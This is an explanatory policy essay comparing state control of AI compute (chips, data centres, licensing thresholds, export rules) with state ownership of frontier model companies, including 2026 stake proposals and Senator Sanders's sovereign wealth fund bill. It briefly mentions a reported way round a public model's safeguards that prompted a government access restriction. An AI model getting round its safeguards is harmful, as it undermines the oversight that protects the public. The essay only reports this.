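# Nationalising Compute or Nationalising Frontier AI Models: The Case for Each

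## What does it mean to nationalise compute or to nationalise AI models?

Nationalisation usually means transferring a private business or industry to the state, as many countries did with railways and coal mines in the twentieth century. The word is less clear when applied to artificial intelligence, because a government that wanted control of the technology could take over either of two very different kinds of property. One is compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. The other is the models themselves, along with the companies whose staff know how to build the next ones.

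Nationalising compute means government control over the use of large-scale compute, either through state ownership or through binding decisions about who may use how much and for what purpose. Nationalising models means government ownership of frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their day. A state would get them by acquiring the companies that build them or by merging those companies into its own project. Only the definition for compute includes control without ownership, because binding orders about chips can give a government most of what owning them would, whereas orders about a model leave the model and the people who understand it with the company.

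### From the chip to the paying user

A model such as Anthropic's Claude begins with chips. Firms like Nvidia design them but do not make them. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts TSMC's share of the contract market for advanced chips at about 90 per cent in 2020, and Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at more than 90 per cent. Those figures are several years old, and Nvidia's share looks smaller when all AI computing power is counted. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, puts it at just over 60 per cent, with Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, making up most of the rest.

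The chips then go into data centres, where most belong to hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, rather than to the firms the public associates with chatbots. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Nvidia's sales are similarly concentrated, with four or five customers bringing in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, though this estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips. These figures count compute by the owner's nationality, not by location, and American hyperscalers commonly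 build abroad, so some of their compute is in other countries.

The next step is the training run, the computation that produces the model. Software processes vast amounts of data on thousands of linked chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it goes. Engineers measure a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. No publicly known model had reached that figure when the order came out.

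A frontier company conducts the run, usually on machines that another company owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud firm, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of a second site from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, by contrast, mostly use hardware that their parent companies own.

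The training run produces the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. The weights are the frontier company's main product, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Running it is called inference. A user types a question, the chips use the weights to process it, and an answer comes back. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular model needs thousands, and across the industry inference uses more computing power than training. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business, now several years old, that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. Some customers pay the frontier company directly. Others buy access through a cloud company that holds working copies of the model and runs them on its own account. OpenAI, for example, takes a share of the revenue from such sales without operating the machines.

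OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of working capacity at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. These estimates are tentative, but they suggest that enough compute is used for other purposes to affect what a government would acquire through nationalisation. If it bought OpenAI today, it would acquire a set of leases and very few chips, whereas taking over every large AI data centre would bring in a great deal unrelated to frontier models, including the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

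Controlling compute may become much closer to controlling frontier AI than it is now. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power each year through 2025, while the world's stock about tripled. If the two leading companies began with a fifth of that stock and kept outgrowing it at that rate, they would be using about 80 per cent of it within five years.

### Chips cannot be copied, and weights can

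The debate rests on a physical difference between compute and model weights. A chip can do only so many operations a second, and whatever capacity one user is using is unavailable to everyone else. Making another chip requires a factory. Weights are information, so anyone with access to the file can copy it at almost no cost, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute and trained models on four properties that make a thing governable:

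| Property | Compute | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can an outsider find it? | High | Low |
| Excludability: can its holder keep others from using it? | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability: can an inspector measure it? | High | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration: do few firms produce it? | High | High |

These are judgements, not measurements. In the last row, trained models come from as narrow a source as chips do, but they are harder to control once the file of weights exists. Whoever holds a data centre can count its chips and cut off a user, at the extreme by pulling the network cable. A government that seizes a set of weights gets a copy, and it has sole possession only if every other copy is destroyed or under guard. Running a stolen copy takes so little hardware that nobody could reliably find it.

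*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) points out that a frontier model also loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If that gap holds, a state that took only a model's weights would find a rough equivalent available to download about four months later. That is why proposals to nationalise models are nearly always proposals to take the company, including its staff, research methods and unfinished work.

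Compute also ages, because world capacity has been doubling about every seven months. A government that took a fixed stock of chips and bought no more would see its share of the total halve in that time. It could restore its share by buying more chips, provided manufacturers would sell them. A government that took over a frontier AI company would have to retain the researchers, whom no state can own.

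### Which asset, and how much control

The word "nationalise" conflates two questions: which asset the government takes and how far its control goes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the degree of control as a continuum, with formal seizure at the far end. One of the vaguer ideas for compute is modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American federal corporation that took charge of the region's dams. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes calls for similar public management of computing capacity and power. The table lists this idea alongside several other proposals and measures.

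| Degree of control | Compute | Weights | Company and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | US order of 2023 (since revoked): report training runs above 10^26 FLOP | US order of June 2026: voluntary 30-day route for government access before release | |
| Allocation | Kim: public management of computing capacity | | |
| Part ownership | US government stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, a chip maker | | Reported OpenAI idea: a 5 per cent government stake |
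| Full ownership | Schneier and Sanders: AI operations run like public utilities | | Schneier and Sanders: OpenAI and Anthropic become public laboratories |

The rows are in order of ownership, but more ownership does not always mean more control. The Intel stake, for which the Commerce Department committed up to $8.9 billion, gives Washington a tenth of a manufacturer but no say over who uses which chips in which data centre. It also has little to do with AI compute. The chip data behind Epoch AI's ownership figures cover Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not Intel. A stake in Nvidia would be more relevant, and President Trump has said that he thought about one, though Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* reports no talks with the company. Without changing ownership, a binding order telling cloud companies which customers to serve first would still give the government more control over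 the industry than a small stake in Nvidia would.

A state can also gain ownership without taking anything. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recounts how India's government funds computing capacity and gives domestic developers access to it, and may ask for a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) argues for a similar approach in the United States, with government capacity in parts of the technology and utility-style regulation of private firms. A state that builds its own data centre owns compute, but it has not nationalised compute in any useful sense while everyone else's remains outside its control.

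### Soft nationalisation

Governments seldom move straight from the top row of such a table to the bottom. In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke called the gradual route "soft nationalisation", meaning that government control of AI companies grows through many policy measures, without outright ownership. They presented this as a forecast of what the US government would do, not as a recommendation.

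Their account lists thirteen sets of levers, most of which run from mild to severe. In management, a government might begin with advisers and end by choosing a company's executives, as the US government did with the mortgage lenders Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. In finance, the steps go from a minority shareholding to a golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions, then a majority stake and finally a full buyout. For compute, they are reporting, caps on use, permits, a central body that approves large allocations, and finally state ownership of some or all of the major clusters. Nationalising compute and nationalising the companies are therefore the last steps of two separate sequences, and a government could pursue one without the other.

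Cheng and Katzke expect full takeover only as a last resort, mainly because it would cost so much. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business. American officials also tend to believe that private competition put the country ahead. Cheng and Katzke think some combination of lesser measures would satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly every case. Only one of their scenarios involves a full acquisition. In it, the government takes over a small biotechnology start-up in 2035 whose AI makes lethal viruses easy to design. It buys out the shareholders, hires the staff and claims the intellectual property.

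They also separate ownership from control. A government mostly wants control of particular things, such as cyber operations, weapons development and China's access to the technology. It could firmly control those while owning almost nothing and leaving ordinary commercial use largely alone. If so, ownership seems to add too little to justify the legal and political trouble.

How well this argument holds up depends on how frightened the government is. Cheng and Katzke list the obstacles that an ordinary industry would present in ordinary times, but a president who believed that machines far beyond human ability were a year away might accept a trillion-dollar price and a string of lawsuits. They answer that officials would need perhaps three to five years to become that alarmed, and would try milder measures first. This is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't settle where the process would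 end. They also concede that their term is weak at the mild end, where it covers monitoring and government contracts, which most people would call regulation or procurement.

Nationalisation became a practical political question in 2026. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of Claude raised the question of who sets the limits on a model that the state relies on. Anthropic then withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The Cairo Review argues that this decision conceded that some models are too consequential to launch like ordinary products. The government later ordered a temporary restriction on access to a related public model, Fable 5, after a reported way round its safeguards, although it had no settled procedure for such decisions. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization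 or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI. Government ownership had also become a familiar policy tool. By late 2026 the federal government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and stakes in the frontier companies were under open discussion. However, Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier companies when a reporter asked him in October, according to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*.

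So far this fits the 2024 forecast fairly well, except that the levers have been used more by improvisation than by plan. It gives little guidance on whether a government should take compute or models, and no published work seems to compare the two options directly. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with trained models as objects of regulation, but do not ask who should own either. Cheng and Katzke include both in their list but do not compare them. Schneier and Sanders come nearest. Their plan, which applies only if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, would split each company in two. Research would go to something like a national laboratory under Congress, and computing operations would go to local or regional utilities. They want the public to have both halves, and do not say which it should take if it could have only one.

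## How would a government control computing power?

A government can control compute without owning any chips. It has to know where the chips are and who is using them, decide which large uses to allow, check that users comply, and cut off those who don't. Sastry and colleagues group this work into three capacities: visibility, which means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI; allocation, which means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom; and enforcement, which means being able to respond when someone breaks the rules. They describe what is possible without recommending any of it, and they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be worth having.

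Proposals to control computing power start with chips because, in one comparison of the inputs to a model, only chips are easy to detect, withhold and count and also come from a concentrated supply chain. Algorithms are hard to detect, and they spread as soon as someone publishes them. Civil liberties limit what a state may do to control researchers.

The paper appeared in February 2024, when a large cluster already filled a building the size of several football fields, and clusters have since become easier to spot. Its example was an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which drew a little over 25 megawatts. Stargate UAE, a cluster planned for Abu Dhabi, has a capacity of one gigawatt, about forty times as much, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. Chip design, however, has become less concentrated as Google and Amazon install more of their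 own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts his company's share of capital spending at about 40 per cent among the major cloud providers and about 80 per cent among other operators of AI infrastructure, though he has a commercial interest in these figures. TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so the most concentrated stage of the supply chain has not changed.

The US government has less visibility into domestic computing power than it once did. The 2023 executive order made companies report their largest training runs and the location and total power of their large clusters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, then proposed regulations to require such reports regularly in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President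 Trump revoked the underlying executive order the following year.

### From a count to a cut-off

To count computing power, a government would start by using satellite images and power use to find large data centres. Most of these hold general-purpose machines, however, and satellite images don't show which kind are inside. Governments can also ask the operators. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

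A registry would be more precise. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors would compare the ledger with the chips on site. Each chip would need an identifier that its owner could not remove or copy, and Sastry and colleagues call how to add one cheaply an open question. Chips sold before the registry opened would be missing from it, but their share of world capacity would shrink fast. If that capacity keeps doubling every seven months, a registry of new chips alone would cover half of it after seven months and seven-eighths after twenty-one.

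A list of chip owners would reveal little about who uses the chips, because most AI development happens on rented machines. Cloud companies know how much each customer uses, since they bill by the chip-hour. A reporting rule would require them to verify each customer's identity, as banks do under "know your customer" rules, and to tell the regulator when a customer's use passes a set level. Developers would file their own reports, which the regulator could compare with those from the cloud companies. Together, the reports would show how far along every frontier company was, so foreign spies and commercial rivals would want them. Sastry and colleagues also worry that information could leak when the regulator's employees leave to work for the companies it oversees.

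To move beyond reporting requirements and control computing power, a government needs the authority to refuse its use. Under a licensing system, a company would apply before starting a large training run, and the agency would approve the application, reject it or attach conditions such as safety tests. An agency with allocation powers would also decide how to divide up computing capacity. Sastry and colleagues list four ways it might use these powers: favour beneficial uses, spread capacity across or within countries, change the overall pace of AI progress, or pool chips in a joint project.

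Whatever the purpose, the agency would need a rule for dividing computing power among users, and American export policy offers two models, a quota and a queue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which changed the terms on which some chips may go to China, includes a quota. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States. The Gain AI Act would have created a queue by giving American companies first claim on AI chips before any went to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against the act with White House support, and it was dropped from the 2025 defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At home, a quota might reserve a tenth of every large cluster for universities, while a queue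 might put the armed forces first. If the law allowed it, an administration could also use either one to deny computing power to a company it disliked.

The agency would then have to check that chips were where their owners claimed and were being used as the licence allowed. Checking location is easier. The Chip Security Act, a bill to stop chip smuggling to China, would require a mechanism for tracking exported chips through inspections, company attestations or signals sent by the chip itself. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since claimed that Nvidia's own representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026),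 they put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the committee text asks only for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows the date can hide violations beforehand.

Checking what chips are used for is harder. The low-level instructions a chip receives reveal little about the project they belong to, and reading a customer's data to learn more could expose trade secrets or personal information. Sastry and colleagues suggest less intrusive evidence. Training and inference produce different patterns of traffic between chips, so an operator might tell them apart without seeing the contents. Chips might also keep encrypted logs of their work, which a developer could later show to an inspector. These were research proposals in 2024, and a government that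 wanted to license particular uses soon would depend mostly on cloud companies' billing records and developers' honesty.

A government can easily cut off a violator that rents computing power, because the cloud company can close its account. If the violator runs its own chips, the government would have to order it to stop, and if it refused, officials could disconnect the building from the network or the power supply. Sastry and colleagues also list controls built into the hardware, including limits on how many chips can link together, remote disabling, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. A remote off-switch would need very strong security, since anyone who stole access to it could also shut down computing at hospitals and banks. Withholding more computing power would also give people more reason to evade the controls.

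### The state as landlord

A government that owned the data centres would do much of this routinely. It would build, buy or take over the sites and rent capacity to companies, universities and its own agencies. Like any cloud company, it would know its customers, meter their use and be able to end their leases. It would still have to monitor their workloads to know what they were computing, which would raise the same privacy problems as before.

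A government that owned the chips would also have to decide who could use them. If it rented them to the highest bidder, the frontier companies could probably outbid most other tenants, and the government would gain more revenue than control over how the chips were used. If a committee chose the tenants instead, it would need the same criteria as a licensing agency. The government would also have to control nearly all of the large clusters, because otherwise a tenant it rejected could rent from a private provider such as Amazon.

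Existing public programmes are much too small for that. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000. OpenAI was using the equivalent of some 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Isambard-AI has about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's compute and JUPITER about 1.4 per cent. India's subsidised scheme had gathered more than 38,000 chips by late 2025, but it relies largely on private suppliers. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced a larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle at a national laboratory in Illinois. It would be comparable to a large private training cluster.

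Saudi Arabia comes closer to the landlord model. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that aims for more than six gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2034, according to The National. The project Humain announced with Nvidia in October 2026 was for only 84 megawatts.

University researchers gain a lot from programmes like Britain's, because they could never afford such machines themselves. But the programmes give a government almost no control over frontier AI, because its developers don't need the machines.

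### What a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would catch

A licensing agency would have to decide how much computation someone could use without permission. If it set the limit in FLOP, anyone could estimate from the hardware whether a training run would cross it. For example, a cluster might have 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100 in ordinary training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

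100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is three times the old American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The cluster would pass that threshold on its 29th day, and a cluster of about 32,000 chips would just reach it in the full ninety days. A company with 8,000 chips would need a year. A regulator that knew how many chips a company had rented could therefore tell in advance whether a run of that size was possible, without inspecting the company's code.

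With a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4 and the largest version of Llama 3.1 would not have needed a licence, but Grok 4 would have. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta gave a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. At this threshold the agency would deal with only a few companies, all of them well known. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and by the middle of 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that.

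Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for the earlier, less capable GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into the stages that follow the main training run. Some narrow systems, such as those trained only on biological data, could be dangerous with far less compute than any general-purpose model, which Sastry and colleagues list as one of the limits of governing AI through compute.

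### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^26 today, so a legal limit fixed at 10^26 would permit nine times as much effective compute. To stop capability from rising, the government would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which some 3,600 of the chips in the example could perform in ninety days. Far more organisations can afford 3,600 chips than the 32,000 needed for the original limit, so the agency would have to license more and smaller users every year.

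It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from language models built between 2012 and 2023, that it halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is an eightfold efficiency gain over two years, with a range of about threefold to 28-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year, or sixteenfold over two years. If a government based its compute limit on the low end of Epoch's range and progress matched the high end, the limit would be more than eight times too high within two years.

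Algorithmic progress is a stronger objection to fixed limits on computing power than to allocating it. If an agency gives one company ten times as many chips as another, the first still has ten times as many after better algorithms help both. But allocation can't limit what the smaller company can do in absolute terms, which matters more if the fear is of a weapon that anyone might build.

Open-weight models create a similar problem, and some of the strongest come from Chinese developers whom an American licence could not bind. If open-weight models stay about four months behind the best closed models, a government that restricted a dangerous capability to licensed companies would have only that long to repair vulnerable software or warn hospitals. Controlling chips helps little once a model is published, and Sastry and colleagues note that developers can often compress a large model to run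 on a wider range of machines.

A limit on training would not stop a developer from improving results by running a model many times and choosing the best answer, which can sometimes let a smaller model match a larger one. Rationing inference, the computing used to run models, would give a government real power over mass deployment. Heavy use needs thousands of chips, so an agency could decide whether a model served a million people or a thousand. It would have hardly any power over a small group running a copy for its own purposes.

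### Chips abroad and the measures of November 2026

A domestic licence also does not apply abroad, where a developer can rent chips as easily as at home. Data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

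The United States can regulate some of these chips because its export law still applies to American technology after it leaves the country. In November 2026 it extended that law to cover the use of chips as well as their shipment. The rule was published on 19 November, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, and took effect the same day. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries on an American list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries count too.

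The amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers ordinary commercial renting as well as frontier training. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among linked sites.

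In several ways, this rule already applies the system described above to foreigners. Data centres must establish who owns and controls their customers. If a data centre won't share enough of that information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A centre that starts serving a restricted company with chips it already has needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule also distinguishes between purposes. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see, once someone has filed the required report.

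Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials consider the risk of diversion there unusually high. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports listing the parties to each transaction, the product, its performance, the quantity and the destination, which amount to a partial chip registry. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination that requires a licence, with an exception for preapproved organisations.

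The US government gave up a control over models in the same document. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained on at least 10^26 operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The administration never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it, including the controls on weights, but worldwide controls on chips remain.

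The day after the rule took effect, Trump went much further. He told a press conference that his government would not let American companies build data centres in other countries, then said they could but would face "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that he said he had not yet told his own officials. He named a project in Finland, where Google plans to invest $15 billion, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. He gave no rate, date or legal basis for the tax, and Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, points out that Congress holds the power to tax.

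Congress was also considering several bills. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users of cloud services, passed the House in January but had not become law by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Eastland reports that in early December congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act and two related bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

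| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Licenses chips for data centres that serve Chinese and other listed companies | In force since 19 November |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some weights | Withdrawn, never enforced |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would extend export controls to foreign cloud users | Passed by the House only |
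| Chip Security Act | Would require location checks on exported chips | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Tax on American data centres abroad | Would penalise companies that build overseas | Threatened, with no text or legal basis |

The tax would be a much cruder instrument, but it would bring more compute within reach of US government orders, which would help a president who wanted to allocate chips. It would also be costly, because companies build abroad to give foreign customers quick responses and to comply with laws that require some data to stay in a country. Those customers would still need computing power, and The National suggests that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates might speed up their own projects to supply it. Washington would then be dealing with foreign, often state-backed owners, and its main leverage over them would be its control of further chip shipments.

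## How would a government take over frontier models and their makers?

A government that wants frontier models has to deal with the companies that build them. It can take a minority or controlling stake in a company, buy one outright, or force several to merge into a single state project.

| Route | What the state gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Part of the dividends and of any rise in the share price, perhaps with votes or a board seat | The power to decide anything alone, unless the terms include a veto |
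| Controlling stake | The choice of directors, and through them executives and strategy | The other owners' part of the profits |
| Full acquisition | Weights, code, research records, unfinished models and contracts | Rented data centres, and any staff who leave |
| Forced merger | The same assets from several companies, in one organisation | Foreign rivals and models already published |

A share normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can issue shares without votes. The vote matters because shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive decides which models to train and when to release them. A state with non-voting shares has no part in these decisions. It collects any dividends and can sell its shares if it dislikes what the company does. Even with votes, a holder of 5 per cent will lose a contested decision unless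 the other owners are almost evenly divided.

A state with a controlling stake can pick most of the directors. The private shareholders keep their share of the profits and can usually sue directors who put the wishes of the largest owner ahead of the company's interests. A government with 51 per cent of OpenAI could replace its chief executive, Sam Altman, but it might end up in court if it then made the company drop its most profitable product.

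A government that acquires a company outright removes the other shareholders and takes on the company's contracts, including the leases on its computing power. If those leases survived the change of owner, a government that bought Anthropic would owe rent to Amazon, Google and xAI. It would also have to end or renegotiate the agreements that give cloud companies working copies of the models. The government would have to separate the laboratories at Google and Meta from their parent companies before buying them.

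A forced merger would probably require Congress to order the companies to hand their frontier work to one organisation and forbid anyone else to train comparable models. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a state project, but none of the 2026 proposals described below goes that far. Engineers generally can't combine the weights of models that different companies designed separately, so the merged project would have to continue one company's line or start a new one with all the companies' methods, staff and chips. Enforcing the ban on rival models would in practice mean licensing large-scale compute, whereas the other three routes don't require any control over outsiders' chips.

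### The 5 per cent stake

President Trump began talking about public ownership of AI companies in June 2026. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on 5 June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month, he was still considering government stakes as a way to make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

Altman proposed a government stake to the administration in 2025, according to a CNBC source cited in Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported some terms, under which OpenAI and other leading AI companies would each put 5 per cent of their shares into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil money. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) values OpenAI's contribution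 at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and adds that the deal might need an act of Congress. It mentions no votes or board seats.

OpenAI had its own reasons to offer the shares. It was preparing to list on the stock market and needed enormous sums for chips and data centres, which government support might help cover. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* also describes the offer as an attempt to get closer to an administration that had just delayed one of OpenAI's models. Anthropic had held no such talks by July, according to a Reuters source cited in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. When TIME later asked Trump whether the government might invest in the two companies, he answered "I might". No agreement had become public by early December.

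The government's Intel shares show how much a passive investor can make. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the $8.9 billion holding, which came without a board seat, rose to as much as $61 billion in 2026 before falling to roughly $41 billion by late October, which still left a paper gain of about $32 billion. At US Steel, by contrast, the government has a golden share that gives it a veto, as CBS News notes.

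The administration has also got its way at AI companies in which it owned no stake. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and it kept its restriction on Anthropic's models until the company said it had made fixes. In November, less than two weeks after removing Jensen Huang as chief executive, Nvidia's board reinstated him, allegedly under heavy White House lobbying, according to Mint. Choosing the chief executive is a controlling shareholder's main role. A non-voting 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would bring the public some money but add very little to Washington's existing influence.

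### Senator Sanders's 50 per cent

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June as S. 4825. The bill would give a public fund half of every large AI company through a one-time tax payable only in shares.

Under the U.S. Senate text, companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. The American Action Forum, a policy institute critical of the plan, points out that they couldn't use existing shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury to give the state half, since issuing 50 would give it only a third. An investor's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent. The state would get half of each class of shares, so a founder who keeps control through shares with extra votes would have to share that control equally with the state. Whenever the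 company issued more shares, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the tax rate were 60 per cent.

The bill covers compute as well as models. It applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and related hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Treasury would adjust the training threshold every year to account for more efficient training. Companies that also run other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

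Most of the fund's value would probably come from the compute side. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published with the bill, estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI at its March valuation would be worth $426 billion, or about 6 per cent of that. Much of the rest would presumably be shares in far larger companies, such as Nvidia, and in the AI businesses split off from Google and Microsoft.

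Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would appoint them from lists, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them during their five-year terms only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Under the text, the Senate majority leader would draw up four lists and the Speaker of the House three, so a party that controlled both chambers would draft all seven, although no more than four commissioners could belong to that party. The summary, however, describes the lists as bipartisan.

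The bill tells the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. That number would depend on each company's voting rules, so the public isn't guaranteed the "equal representation" on boards that Sanders promised in his article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Half the votes would block any proposal that needed a majority, and would usually be enough to pass one, because private shareholders rarely all vote the same way. The fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it, which would remove the main legal restraint on a controlling owner.

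Another clause could defeat one of the bill's purposes. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, Sanders says that Americans must be able to slow AI down. But the clause bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. Making OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all pause training together would arguably do that, while pausing only one would let the other two get ahead. The clause is meant to stop the state from turning rivals it half owns into a cartel, and it makes the bill almost the opposite of a forced merger.

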